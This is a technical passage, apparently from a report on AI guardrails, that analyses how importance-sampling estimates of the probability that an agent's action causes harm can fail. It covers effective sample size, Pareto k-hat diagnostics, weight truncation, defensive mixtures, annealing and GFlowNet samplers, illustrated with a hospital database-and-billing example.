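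The formula exp(D) gives at best the order of magnitude of the sample size needed. Here D is 0.1 × log 0.2 + 0.9 × log 900, or about 5.96, so exp(D) is about 390. But a run of 390 draws still has a 68% chance of missing the hard group. The formula averages the logarithms, so the easy group, which needs almost no draws, pulls the result below the 900 for the hard group, which accounts for 90% of the harm. The probability bounds are loose too. At 100 draws the theorem allows up to a 71% chance of reaching half of p, while the actual chance is under 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to derive sharp error bounds. Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2022), in *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals*, use exp(D) to measure the sample size required but warn that the estimates behind it are quite inaccurate at practical sample sizes.

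Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, consider a sequence of problems that may get steadily harder, with rarer events or more dimensions, while the number of draws n may grow too. They found that the ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if ℓ/n converges to 0 for a harmful hypothesis drawn at random from the harm-conditional posterior. So n has to become many times larger than the ℓ of nearly all the harm. This condition also settles the case the earlier theorem left open, where log n differs from D by no more than the usual spread of log ℓ. If log ℓ has no upper limit relative to its spread, log n must exceed D by an amount that becomes many times larger than that spread.

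In the three-group example, the condition requires many more than 900 draws. The table gives the standard deviations of the plain estimate and of the estimate from ordinary posterior sampling, both as percentages of p.

| Draws | Runs that miss the hard group | Error of the harm search | Error of ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 284% | 99% |
| 390 | 68% | 144% | 50% |
| 900 | 41% | 95% | 33% |
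| 9,000 | 0.01% | 30% | 10% |

At every sample size, the search's error is about three times as large as that of drawing hypotheses at random, even though half of its draws are harmful, compared with only 1% of the random ones. To reach a 10% error, the search needs about 81,000 draws, while random drawing needs about 9,900.

### What changes when harm is very rare

The comparison reverses when p is small. In ordinary sampling q equals the posterior, so ℓ is 1/p for every harmful hypothesis, and the condition of Beh and colleagues reduces to n being much larger than 1/p. For a harm search, ℓ depends only on how the search's draws compare with the harm-conditional posterior, not on p. If both harmful groups in the example were 10,000 times less probable and the proposal were unchanged, ℓ would still be 0.2 and 900. With 9,000 draws, the search would still have an error of 30%, while ordinary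 sampling would have an error of about 1,050%.

Beh and colleagues also show that a proposal must draw harmful hypotheses at least a fraction exp(−D) of the time. A search with a low D therefore draws them often, but the converse does not hold. The three-group search draws harmful hypotheses half the time and still fails at 390 draws, because almost all of them come from the wrong group.

In one standard test problem from engineering reliability, the uncertain inputs follow a bell curve in many dimensions, and failure means that they go past some threshold in one particular direction. As the threshold rises, the failure-conditional distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence D from the closest bell-curve proposal settles at about 0.42, so exp(D) is about 1.5. Any number of draws that grows without limit as failure becomes rarer is then enough for an accurate estimate, however slowly it grows.

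That result depends on knowing the direction. By their formula, when p is one in a million, a proposal with the right distance and width but a direction 10 degrees off has an exp(D) of about 3. At 30 degrees off, exp(D) is about 400,000, which is within a factor of three of the million samples that ordinary sampling needs. Practical algorithms have to estimate the direction from earlier samples, and Beh and colleagues do not know whether the favourable result extends to failure regions of other shapes. Searching for harm over hypotheses is harder, because nobody can write down the shape of the harmful region in advance.

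### Where extreme weights come from

The weight of 900 in the example was put in by hand. In practice, extreme weights arise from small mismatches that multiply, as in this adaptation of a coin-tossing example from Chatterjee and Diaconis. Suppose a harmful hypothesis consists of 100 yes-or-no details, the harm-conditional posterior answers yes to each with probability 0.7, and the search guesses at random. Each yes multiplies ℓ by 1.4 and each no multiplies it by 0.6. Each factor is moderate, but the product of 100 of them varies enormously, and exp(D), the approximate number of draws needed, is about 3,700. With 200 details, D doubles, which squares the number of draws to about 14 million.

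The weights in a real harm search are products of this kind. The logarithm of a weight is the log-prior, plus the log-likelihood of each data point, minus the log-probability of each step by which the search wrote the hypothesis. If a language model writes the hypothesis, each step is a token, which is a word fragment. When many of these terms vary more or less independently, their sum follows a bell curve whose standard deviation grows with the square root of their number. For example, if the discrepancy at each token has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 5. The weight is the exponential of the sum, so its distribution has a heavy upper tail.

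A standard deviation of 5 in log ℓ is enough to make the method impractical. Suppose log ℓ is normally distributed among the harmful draws, with standard deviation σ. Since ℓ must average 1 over these draws, the mean of log ℓ is −σ²/2. With σ = 5 the mean is −12.5, and the median harmful draw has an ℓ of about four millionths. Under the harm-conditional posterior the mean is +12.5, so D is 12.5 and exp(D) is about 270,000.

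The more familiar criterion uses the variance. The average of ℓ² is exp(σ²), or about 7 × 10¹⁰, which is the number of draws needed to reduce the standard error of the estimate to p. The two criteria differ by a factor of more than 250,000, and neither gives the number of draws a guardrail needs. At 270,000 draws, half of the harm lies on hypotheses whose ℓ is greater than the number of draws. Only about 7% of runs find one of these hypotheses, and the other 93% give estimates that average half of p. It takes about 6 billion draws before 98% of the harm lies on hypotheses whose ℓ is less than the number of draws. At 7 × 10¹⁰ draws, the standard error still equals p, but most runs would land within 10% of p because the hypotheses responsible for the variance hold less than 1% of the harm.

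Weather forecasters met this problem in particle filters, which track a changing system by keeping a set of weighted guesses about its state and reweighting them with each new observation. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, analysed the case where the likelihood is a product over many independent components. In the simplest bell-curve setting, the largest weight tends to 100% of the total unless the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of components. A review, *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017), explains this by comparing the two largest weights. Their ratio is roughly exp(σ × gap), where σ is the standard deviation of the log weights and the gap shrinks only like 1/√(2 log n) as the number of guesses n grows. With 1,000 guesses the gap is about 0.27, so the largest weight is typically about four times the second largest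 at σ = 5, and more than 200 times at σ = 20.

Having many components does harm only by spreading out the log-weights. *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (2015) states the requirement in terms of the variance of the log-weights, and notes that numerical weather prediction typically involves millions of observations, which may make the required sample infeasible. For a guardrail, a long record of evidence does no damage if the search uses the evidence, since the likelihood terms in γ and the choices in q then largely cancel. A search that ignores the evidence gets the full spread. If someone asks a language model to imagine disasters without showing it the server's logs, and each of 1,000 log lines shifts the log-likelihood with a standard deviation of 0.5, then σ is about 16 and D about 125, and no computer could make enough draws.

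### Infinite variance

When the log-weights follow a bell curve, the variance of the weights is huge but finite. The variance becomes infinite when the proposal's probabilities fall off too fast compared with the posterior's. Suppose the total posterior probability of hypotheses of a given length halves with each extra clause, while their total proposal probability falls to a quarter. The average squared weight is the sum of posterior squared over proposal, and here every length contributes the same amount, so the sum is infinite. Deligiannidis and colleagues give the corresponding cases for continuous distributions. If the posterior and proposal are bell curves with the same centre, the weights have infinite variance when the proposal's variance is half the posterior's or less.

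The estimate still converges to p, but the usual rule that a hundred times as many draws cuts the error tenfold no longer applies. For weights with a finite average m-th power, where m is between 1 and 2, Deligiannidis and colleagues prove that the error of SNIS shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(m−1)/m). Guaranteeing a tenfold cut therefore takes 1,000 times as many draws when m = 1.5 and a million times as many when m = 1.2. Their formula for the bias of SNIS doesn't apply either, because it assumes slightly more than a finite average squared weight. The standard error calculated from the drawn weights is always finite, even when the true one is infinite.

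If hypotheses have a maximum length, the variance is finite again, but this helps little. A run too short to sample the rare long hypotheses gives the same estimate with or without that limit.

Infinite variance does not always mean bad estimates. In the reliability problem above, the best bell-curve proposal needs only a handful of draws to get the order of magnitude right, even though its weights have infinite variance at every p below one half. The proposal is narrow in the direction of failure, so it gives too little probability to the far tail of the failure region, but that tail contains hardly any of the failure probability. Beh and colleagues call the combination puzzling. They conjecture that ordinary sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for it to work too.

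Cérou and colleagues construct a case with two large weights. In a version with round numbers, 99% of the harm has an ℓ of 100 and the other 1% has an ℓ of 100 million. The average of ℓ² is about a million, while exp(D) is about 115. A run of 10,000 draws almost always misses the larger weight, which lowers the estimate only by that weight's share of the harm, about 1%. The random error is about 10%, so this is still a good estimate for a guardrail with a fixed refusal threshold.

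### Which way a run errs

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyze runs in which the number of draws grows as a power of 1/p, but too slowly for the estimate to converge to p. With a poorly chosen proposal, either the run contains no instance of the event and the estimate is zero, or the estimate settles on the probability of a smaller event, made up of the parts of the true event that the proposal can reach with the draws available. Their analysis, which goes back to Choi's 2014 dissertation, applies to sums of many independent terms.

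A search for the most extreme disasters can end up estimating the probability of a smaller event than harm as a whole. Suppose a quantity has a standard normal distribution and causes harm above 4.75, which happens about once in a million times, and the search draws from a normal distribution of the same width centred on 8. Almost every draw is harmful, but 71% of the harm probability lies between 4.75 and 5, and a run of 100 draws has only a 7% chance of including a value in that range. The other 93% of runs give estimates that average less than 30% of the true probability. A language model pushed to imagine ever worse catastrophes could likewise miss the ordinary accidents that make up most of the risk.

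The other common cause of a low estimate is a second kind of harm that the search overlooks. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a rare event with two sides, one far above the average and the other almost equally far below it. A proposal centred on the more probable side almost never reaches the other, so with 1,000 draws the estimate is almost certain to be about 46% too low. The paper considers this arguably acceptable, since the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), on testing safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, treats the same situation as a hazard that arises even though the estimator is unbiased. In its setting the overlooked side may be the more probable one, and the estimate is then too low by far more than half.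 An estimate of half the true probability is tolerable when the threshold for a decision is ten times higher or lower than that probability, but you can't tell from the samples whether the missing share is 46% or 99%.

SNIS can also overestimate, as it did when harmless draws were scarce. Suppose a run reaches a fraction a of the harm and a fraction b of the whole posterior. The numerator is then about a × p and the denominator about b, so the estimate is about p × a/b. It is too low when the run covers the harmful hypotheses less completely than the whole posterior (a < b), and too high when it covers them more completely (a > b). In the three-group example, a is 0.1 and b is 0.991, so the estimate is about 0.1p.

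SNIS overestimates the probability of harm when the example is reversed. Suppose harmful hypotheses hold 0.01 of the posterior and take half of the draws, while a hard-to-find benign group holds 0.9 of the posterior and takes one draw in 1,000. The remaining 0.09 is benign and easy to find. In 90% of runs of 100 draws, the search misses the hard-to-find group, so a is 1, b is 0.1, and SNIS gives 0.1, ten times the true value. The same error would arise in a harm search that produces only a few stock harmless explanations. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that when the proposal is far from the posterior and the run is too short, there is an event of small probability to which SNIS assigns exactly 1 in almost every run. That event is the set of hypotheses that the search covers well.

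Using separate proposals for the numerator and for Z does not change the rule, although a and b then depend on different searches. A developer who puts effort into estimating Z but neglects the search for harm gets estimates that are too low.

A half-and-half mixture of an ordinary sampler and a harm search limits both errors if the ordinary sampler is accurate. It brings b close to 1 and keeps ℓ at or below 2/p. When p is 0.01, ℓ is at most 200, so a few thousand draws are enough to rule out a severe underestimate. When p is one in a million, the limit on ℓ is 2 million, and the estimate will still usually be too low if the search neglects an important kind of harm.

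Some researchers accept an upward error on purpose. To test driving systems, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*) train a neural network to draw a boundary around the whole region of failures, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. If the network is weak, the boundary is loose and the estimate is too high. The guarantee that the boundary encloses every failure requires that pushing the inputs further in the dangerous direction never makes the system safe again. Hypotheses about what an AI agent's action will do have no obvious direction of that kind.

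## Effective sample size, other warning signs, and repairs to unstable weights

In the three-group example, nine runs in ten missed the billing-job hypotheses and estimated the harm probability at a tenth of its true value, yet their samples looked normal. Statisticians have standard checks for weighted samples and standard repairs for unstable weights. The common checks use only the weights a run has drawn, so they can detect an uneven sample but not a missing group. Some of the repairs also bias the estimate, and a downward bias is the worst kind for a guardrail.

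### Where the effective sample size comes from

The usual check is the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The ESS is n when all n weights are equal and about 1 when one weight is far larger than the others combined. People usually treat 1,000 weighted draws with an ESS of 200 as equivalent to 200 draws from the posterior itself.

This reading goes back to a 1992 technical report by Kong, a statistician at the University of Chicago. Kong defined the ESS as n times the variance of an average of n ordinary posterior draws, divided by the variance of the SNIS estimate from n weighted draws. With the large-sample variance of SNIS from earlier, and r for the normalised weight π/q, the definition becomes

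ESS = n × Var(h) / Σ π(θ) r(θ) (h(θ) − p)²

where Var(h) is the variance of the harm score over the posterior. Both variances depend on p, so nobody can compute them in advance. Kong's approximation amounts to replacing the posterior average of the product r × (h − p)² with the product of the two separate averages. Var(h) then appears above and below the line and cancels, leaving n / Σπr. The sum Σπr equals the average of r² under the proposal, and estimating that average from the drawn weights gives the familiar formula.

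Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) reconstructed the whole derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. They found no published article containing the last step, only a 2010 blog post by one of them.

The replacement causes no problem if a hypothesis's weight is unrelated to how far its harm score lies from the average. A harm search deliberately breaks this assumption, because it uses how harmful a hypothesis looks to decide how often to draw it, which sets its weight. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that the term they dropped was not guaranteed to be negligible, but they liked that the result did not involve h.

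### What the formula reads in a harm search

A run of 100 draws that misses the billing job contains about 50 benign hypotheses with a weight of 1.98 and about 50 database hypotheses with a weight of 0.002. Its ESS is about 50. Computing the ESS on the harmful draws alone makes the sample look even better, because all 50 have the same weight and their ESS is therefore 50, the maximum.

The standard error calculated from the same draws is no more useful. It is about 0.0002 on an estimate of 0.001, so the true p of 0.01 is about 44 standard errors away. The method's actual relative error at 100 draws is 284%.

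In the 9% of runs that find one billing-job hypothesis, the ESS drops from 50 to 42, while the ESS on the harmful draws drops from 50 to about 1 because a single weight of 9 exceeds all the others combined. Elvira and colleagues suggest a version of this second ESS that multiplies each weight by |h| before applying the formula. For a guardrail, it is a better check than the ordinary ESS, but it reveals the problem only in runs that have already found the neglected harm.

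Even if the guardrail knew the exact distribution of the weights, the approximation would give 49 effective draws out of 100, while the true figure, from Kong's definition, is about 12. The term that Kong dropped makes up three quarters of the variance here, because the billing-job hypotheses have both large weights and harm scores far from the average.

The approximation can also be wrong in the other direction, by enormous factors. In the table, p is one in a million, there are 1,000 draws, and the search samples in proportion to the posterior within the harmful hypotheses and within the harmless ones.

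| Share of draws that are harmful | ESS from the formula | Ordinary draws it is worth | Typical error of SNIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (ordinary sampling) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,200% |
| 50% | 500 | 250 million | 6.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 9.9 million | 32% |

Ordinary sampling has a perfect effective sample size (ESS) even when harm is so rare that the estimate is almost always zero. Elvira and colleagues show this with a bell curve as both target and proposal. All the weights equal 1, so the ESS stays at the full sample size n, while the relative error of an estimated tail probability grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

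The effective sample size (ESS) formula cannot give a number above n, so it doesn't measure any of the benefit of a good search. It also cannot go below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance and its true effective sample size is zero. If an algorithm copies its high-weight samples and resets the weights to be equal, as particle filters do, the ESS returns to n even if all n samples are copies of the same hypothesis.

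A low ESS is therefore weaker evidence of failure than people generally assume. In the last row of the table, a search with an ESS of 10 has one hundredth the error of ordinary sampling, although Elvira and Martino call a low ESS a symptom of malfunctioning in their review.

Alternatives to effective sample size that use the same weights also fail to show that a run missed the billing job. One divides 1 by the largest share of the total weight on any single draw, which gives 50 in the run that missed the job. Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed accepting a sample once that largest share falls below a cut-off such as 0.01. With 300 draws, 74% of runs miss the billing job, and a run that misses it has a largest share of about 0.007, so it passes. When Z is known, the average normalised weight should be close to 1, and it is 0.991 in the run that missed the job. Researchers are still proposing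 replacements, such as the "effective number of proposals" in *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026).

### Reading the tail of the weights

A better diagnostic measures how fast the largest weights grow. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the extreme upper end of a sample, to the largest 20 weights from 100 draws, or the largest 94 from 1,000. The distribution's shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail is. The weights have a finite variance when k is below 0.5, and they have no finite average when k is 1 or more. The estimate of k from a run is called k̂ ("k-hat").

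By their rule of thumb, an estimate needs about 10^(1/(1−k̂)) draws, which is 100 at k̂ = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and 10 billion at 0.9. The largest acceptable k̂ for a run of n draws is therefore 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), which is 0.5 at 100 draws and 0.67 at 1,000. They cap this limit at 0.7 however large n is, because above 0.7 the bias of their method outweighs its random error and the reported error becomes unreliable.

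The rule has held up well in tests. In one experiment, Vehtari and colleagues took 10,000 draws from a wide proposal and weighted them towards a bell curve in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights always had a finite maximum, so in theory their variance was finite. By 128 dimensions, only a few weights differed noticeably from zero. At 1,024 dimensions, the maximum possible weight was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight in the sample. k̂ rose as the sample deteriorated and gave a warning, although the true k was below zero.

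They also fitted models to 105 sets of protein measurements from breast tumours, used weighted posterior draws to predict each measurement from the rest, and checked the results by refitting the models without that measurement. The error estimates were accurate when k̂ was below 0.7 and failed above it. For a guardrail, k̂ can therefore detect the instability caused by many small mismatches multiplying. For example, 1,000 weights whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 5 would give a k̂ well above 1.

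The k̂ diagnostic does not detect the problem in the billing job. When a run misses that group, the 20 largest weights all belong to benign hypotheses and equal 1.98. If real weights varied slightly around that value, the fitted tail would be thin and k̂ would be well below the limit of 0.5. Fitting the curve to the weights times the harm scores gives the same result, because every harmful draw has a weight of 0.002.

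Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct an artificial example in which the tail looks thin with high probability but is thick, and they credit Chatterjee and Diaconis with one. They say they have not seen this in their simulations or applications, except with very small samples. But their applications mostly reweight one posterior into a slightly different one, so the two distributions overlap and the weights change gradually from one region to the next. A search over hypotheses about accidents has no such continuity. A language model that readily generates hypotheses about databases may never generate one about billing, and no draw would have an intermediate weight to suggest that something was missing.

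Other uses of k̂ have the same weakness. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) describes a method that fits a simple distribution to a complicated posterior and accepts the fit for a given variable if k̂ is below 0.7. The method computes k̂ from draws from the fitted distribution, so a separate region of the posterior that the fit misses would be unlikely to affect k̂.

### Finding out what the search never draws

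Detecting a neglected group requires harmful hypotheses from a source other than the search. The guardrail can easily check such a hypothesis by computing γ, h and the probability q that the search would have drawn it. If the resulting weight is far above those in the run, the search has neglected that group.

The most direct source is an independent sampler. In the three-group example, 500 ordinary draws from the posterior have a 99% chance of including at least one billing-job hypothesis. Such a hypothesis has a weight of 9 under the search, more than four times the largest weight in a run that missed the group. If harm were 10,000 times rarer, 500 draws would have about a one in 2,000 chance of including one.

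Developers can work around this by first testing the search on more common harms, whose probability ordinary sampling can still estimate. Subedi and colleagues did this for their method of steering a generative climate model towards heatwaves. They checked it on an artificial distribution whose event probabilities they could calculate, from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and compared it with plain Monte Carlo on the climate model. A guardrail developer could do the same on actions with a p of about 1%. Relying on the search at one in a million would still require assuming that it develops no new gaps as the harm gets rarer.

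Another approach is to plant a harmful hypothesis that the search does not know about. The developer raises its prior so that it holds a known share of the posterior. If that share is 0.01 in the three-group example, the true p roughly doubles, to about 0.02. The estimate rises accordingly if the search covers hypotheses of this kind, but otherwise stays at 0.001 in most runs. The planted hypothesis must reach the search only through the prior and the evidence. If the developer adds it to a list of suggestions, the test no longer measures whether the search covers such hypotheses. The guardrail can remove the planted hypothesis from both sums afterwards because its γ is known.

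Planting many hypotheses lets the developer estimate the search's detection rate. If 30 planted hypotheses were random draws from the harm-conditional posterior and the search found them all, the developer could be 95% confident that the search had missed at most about a tenth of the harm. But a developer who could draw from that distribution would not need the search. Planted hypotheses come from people or from another model. If everyone involved thinks of databases first, the search will pass the test and still miss the billing job, so the test is better at revealing gaps than at ruling them out.

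Running several searches with different proposals is an easy way to look for gaps. Repeating the same search helps little, because every run tends to miss the same group. Suppose a second search favours billing jobs as strongly as the first favours databases. In about eight pairs of runs out of ten, the first search estimates p at 0.001 and the second at 0.009. The disagreement shows that at least one estimate is wrong, and here both are too low, because each search misses what the other finds. Two prompts to the same language model may produce more similar proposals than their wording suggests, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that they haven't missed anything.

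### Cutting off and smoothing large weights

When a check shows unstable weights, the simplest repair is truncation, which replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. A rule that Ionides published in 2008 sets the limit at √n times the average weight. The estimate then has a finite variance, and it still converges to the right answer because the limit rises with n.

Limiting the weights biases the estimate, in a direction that depends on which hypotheses have the large weights. In the three-group example, these are the billing-job hypotheses, each with a weight of 9. Ionides's rule would not change their weights at 100 draws, because the limit is about 10.8 in a run that finds one. But if a designer imposed a limit of 3 to get steadier estimates, the average estimate from plain importance sampling would fall from 0.01 to 0.004. The estimate would fall from 0.091 to 0.031 in runs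 that find one billing-job hypothesis and stay the same in runs that find none.

This lowers the root-mean-square error, the usual measure of accuracy, from 284% of p to 112%, because the rare, very high estimates contributed most of the error. But only the runs with high estimates had sampled the billing job.

Truncation instead raises the SNIS estimate when the large weights belong to harmless hypotheses. In the reversed example, a benign group that the search rarely draws holds 0.9 of the posterior and has a weight of 900. Capping the weights at 100 shrinks the denominator, so SNIS converges to 0.05, five times the true probability. Truncation therefore makes a guardrail overcautious if the search over-samples every kind of harm, and too permissive if it under-samples one.

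Pareto smoothing, the repair that Vehtari and colleagues built around k̂, is less crude than truncation. It replaces each of the largest weights with the value the fitted tail curve predicts for its rank, capped at the largest raw weight in the run. In nearly all of their simulations, smoothed weights gave more accurate estimates than raw or truncated weights. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), a preprint of the same work, also describes a case where Ionides's rule fails because one extreme weight raises the average, and with it the truncation limit, so far that other large weights are not truncated. The fitted curve is less sensitive to one extreme value.

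Smoothing still acts much like truncation, and it biases the estimate in the same direction. In a run that finds one billing-job hypothesis, the 20 largest weights are that hypothesis's weight of 9 and 19 benign weights of 1.98. Smoothing cannot raise the 9, and it cannot lower the benign weights because the curve starts at 1.98, so the estimate of p can only stay the same or fall.

The bias is negligible when k is below 0.5 and grows as k rises above that. *Bayesian aggregation of average data* (2016), which uses smoothing to combine the results of drug studies, warns that when k is 1 or more, the smoothed estimate looks stable but probably is biased and understates the uncertainty. It advises against trusting the results in that case and recommends finding a better proposal. In the protein study, Vehtari and colleagues could replace the untrustworthy cases with exact calculations, which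 took 42 hours of computing, but no exact calculation is available for a guardrail.

### Changing the proposal

Mixing other samples into the proposal addresses the cause of the large weights and leaves the estimate unbiased. The earlier half-and-half mixture of an ordinary sampler and a harm search is a defensive mixture, in which some of the draws come from a safe, general-purpose distribution. If a share λ of the draws comes from the posterior itself, no normalised weight can exceed 1/λ.

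The table shows how this and the other repairs affect the three-group example, using plain importance sampling with runs of 100 draws. The true p is 0.01.

| Repair | Average estimate | Runs that miss the billing job | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 90% | 284% |
| Weights limited to 3 | 0.004 | 90% | 112% |
| Half of the draws from the posterior | 0.010 | 61% | 127% |
| A fifth of the draws split evenly between the two kinds of harm | 0.010 | under 0.01% | 27% |
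| Two searches, each with its own weights | 0.010 | almost none | 202% |
| Two searches, shared weights | 0.010 | almost none | 13% |

Taking half of the draws from the posterior more than halves the error, but the error is still larger than the 99% from ordinary sampling alone. This repair helps here only because p is as high as 1%. If harm were 10,000 times rarer, the repair would increase the error, because the posterior half would contain almost no harmful draws and the search would have only half as many draws. A designer who wants the mixture for its harmless draws, which SNIS needs, has to cover rare harm some other way.

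Broad samples can do that. If a fifth of the draws are harmful hypotheses split evenly between database and billing accidents, the error falls to 27%, and it would stay small at any p. To sample broadly from a language model, one can list types of accident and write a prompt for each. This helps only if the list includes the billing job. Otherwise, the broad draws leave fewer for the search, and the estimate is usually too low, as before.

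Broadening the proposal can also fail when hypotheses have many parts. Elvira and Martino describe broadening as the usual safe practice, since giving a region too little probability is a far worse error than giving it too much. Vehtari and colleagues caution against assuming that it always works. In their test in 1,024 dimensions, the proposal had deliberately heavy tails, but slight mismatches in each dimension together ruined the sample.

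The last two rows of the table combine 50 draws from the database search with 50 from its mirror image, a search that favours billing jobs. Both rows use the same draws and differ only in the weights. In the first, the guardrail divides each hypothesis's posterior probability by the q of the search that produced it. In about 5% of runs, the database search draws a billing-job hypothesis, which gets a weight of 9 and makes the estimate jump. In the last row, the guardrail divides by the average of the two q's. Every billing-job hypothesis then has a weight of 0.036, whichever search found it, and the error falls from 202% to 13%.

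Elvira and Martino cite a proof that, for plain importance sampling, the shared weights never have a higher variance than the separate ones, and that the two variances are equal only if all the proposals are the same. They note that the separate version is still widely used and recommend avoiding it where possible. Shared weights take more computation, because the guardrail needs the probability of each hypothesis under every search, including those that did not draw it. With as many searches as draws, the number of these calculations is the square of the number of draws. Dividing the searches into small clusters and averaging q within each one avoids much of this computation, but the best way to form the clusters is still unsettled.

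### Annealing through intermediate distributions

The weights in a harm search become extreme because the search moves from q to the harmful part of the posterior in one step. Annealed importance sampling uses many small steps instead. It follows a sequence of distributions that starts at q and ends at γh, each slightly different from the one before. The sampler draws a hypothesis from q and weights it by the ratio of the second distribution to the first at that hypothesis. It then proposes random edits to the hypothesis and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that leaves the second distribution unchanged. Next it multiplies the weight by the ratio of the third distribution to the second, edits again, and continues through the rest of the sequence. The average of the final weights is an unbiased estimate of Σγh, the numerator of p. If the sequence starts at the posterior instead of q, the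 average estimates p itself, and Z does not need a separate estimate.

In the earlier example with 100 yes-or-no details, the search gives each detail a yes with probability 0.5, while harmful hypotheses have a yes with probability 0.7. Reaching an error of 10% takes about 280 million draws with a single jump. With ten equal steps, and enough edits at each step to refresh the hypothesis completely, it takes about 440 draws, each of which passes through ten stages. Each step changes the probability of a yes by only about two percentage points, so the weights at each stage stay close together.

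Annealing needs a harm score that rises gradually. If the score is 0 or 1, every distribution that includes h gives no probability to harmless hypotheses, so the first step discards nearly all the draws when q is mostly harmless. Subedi and colleagues had this problem with heatwaves, because a yes-or-no event doesn't show which simulations are closer to it. They replaced the event with a smooth score that rises as the simulated weather approaches the threshold. A guardrail would need something similar, such as a measure of how close a hypothesis comes to predicting that the patient records are lost. For many kinds of harm, there is no obvious measure.

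The edits must also refresh the hypotheses. If no series of plausible small edits turns a hypothesis about the database into one about the billing job, each draw stays in the group where it started, and the final sample has the same gap as the original search. Subedi and colleagues prove that their estimate is still unbiased for any steering score, because a poor score affects only the variance. Poor steering produces the usual pattern, in which many runs give estimates that are too low and a few give estimates that are much too high.

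They also give a formula for the ESS of the steered samples when the algorithm never resets its weights. As the number of samples n grows, ESS/n approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how much the steered paths differ from ideal ones. This limit accounts for the paths that the steering neglects, so a finite run that contains none of them will show a higher ESS than the formula implies.

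## Weights when the sampler is a trained neural network

The estimates and repairs so far assume that the guardrail can compute the two numbers in a hypothesis's weight, its plausibility γ and the probability q that the search draws it. In the hospital examples, both were entries in a table. In a working guardrail, a neural network would probably build the hypotheses and another might score them. If either number is wrong, the weight is wrong, and drawing more hypotheses does not correct it.

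### Networks that build hypotheses in proportion to a reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object one part at a time and is meant to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, and researchers have since used it to sample molecules, evolutionary trees and causal graphs. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls this kind of sampling a central part of the Scientist AI programme, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-scoring answers.

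In the hospital case, the network would start from an empty hypothesis and add one claim at a time (the directory is a link, the link points to the patient database, no backup exists) until it chooses to stop. The "flow" in the name is an analogy with water. A fixed total enters at the empty hypothesis and divides at every choice, and the amount that reaches each finished hypothesis should equal its reward. Training adjusts the network until the two are equal. If the reward is γ, a perfectly trained network samples from the posterior, and the total flow it learns is Z.

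To train the sampler to favor harmful hypotheses, a designer could use the reward γ(θ) × (h(θ) + c), where c is a small constant that keeps the reward above zero for harmless hypotheses, as the theory requires. For yes-or-no harm and a small p, setting c equal to p makes about half of the draws harmful, which is the best share for SNIS. The designer doesn't know p, but a rough guess is enough. Even if c is nine times too large or too small, the harmful share stays between about 10% and 90%, where SNIS loses little accuracy.

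A network trained on the reward γh learns a total flow of Σγh, and one trained on γ learns Z, so dividing the first total by the second gives p without weights. This works only if both networks have trained almost perfectly. With weights, the network can be imperfect, provided that the probability of drawing each hypothesis is known.

### One hypothesis, many building orders

That probability is hard to get. A GFlowNet chooses each step with a known probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole building path, written P_F(τ) for a path τ. But the network can reach the same finished hypothesis by adding its claims in a different order. The probability of drawing the hypothesis is the sum over all the paths that lead to it:

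q(θ) = Σ P_F(τ), over all paths τ that end at θ

Five claims that can come in any order have 120 paths, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

A programmer might mistakenly set q to the probability of the one path that the network took, instead of the total probability of all paths to the same hypothesis. Suppose that benign hypotheses have five claims and harmful ones have three, and that the network is equally likely to generate the claims in any order. The probability of one path is then 1/120 of q for a benign hypothesis and 1/6 of q for a harmful one, so benign weights are 120 times too large and harmful weights six times too large. If p is 0.01, the numerator in SNIS grows sixfold and the denominator about 120-fold, so the estimate is about 0.0005, a twentieth of p.

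The same mistake has the opposite effect on plain importance sampling with a known Z, which has no denominator to inflate and gives an estimate of 0.06. If the harmful hypotheses were the longer ones, SNIS would overstate a small p about twentyfold. Accident hypotheses may well be longer, since a disaster often needs several things to go wrong together. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the designer has split hypotheses into parts.

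Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, measured a closely related mistake in a network that drew graphs, which are points joined by lines. When two points play the same role in a graph, joining a new line to either gives the same result, but standard training treats these as two different steps. In one test the network started with six unconnected points and received a reward of 1 for each of the 112 connected graphs it could make, so the total flow should have been 112. The network learned a total flow of 26,706, almost exactly the 26,704 ways to draw those graphs on six numbered points. After the researchers scaled each reward to allow for the graph's symmetries, the network learned 112.

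In a second test, the network assembled molecules from ready-made fragments. The uncorrected version used one symmetrical ring, cyclohexane, 5,220 times in 5,000 molecules, while the corrected version used it 1,042 times. Hypotheses can also have symmetries. For example, a network that names individual servers can generate the single hypothesis "One of the three identical backup servers has failed" in three ways.

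### The path weight

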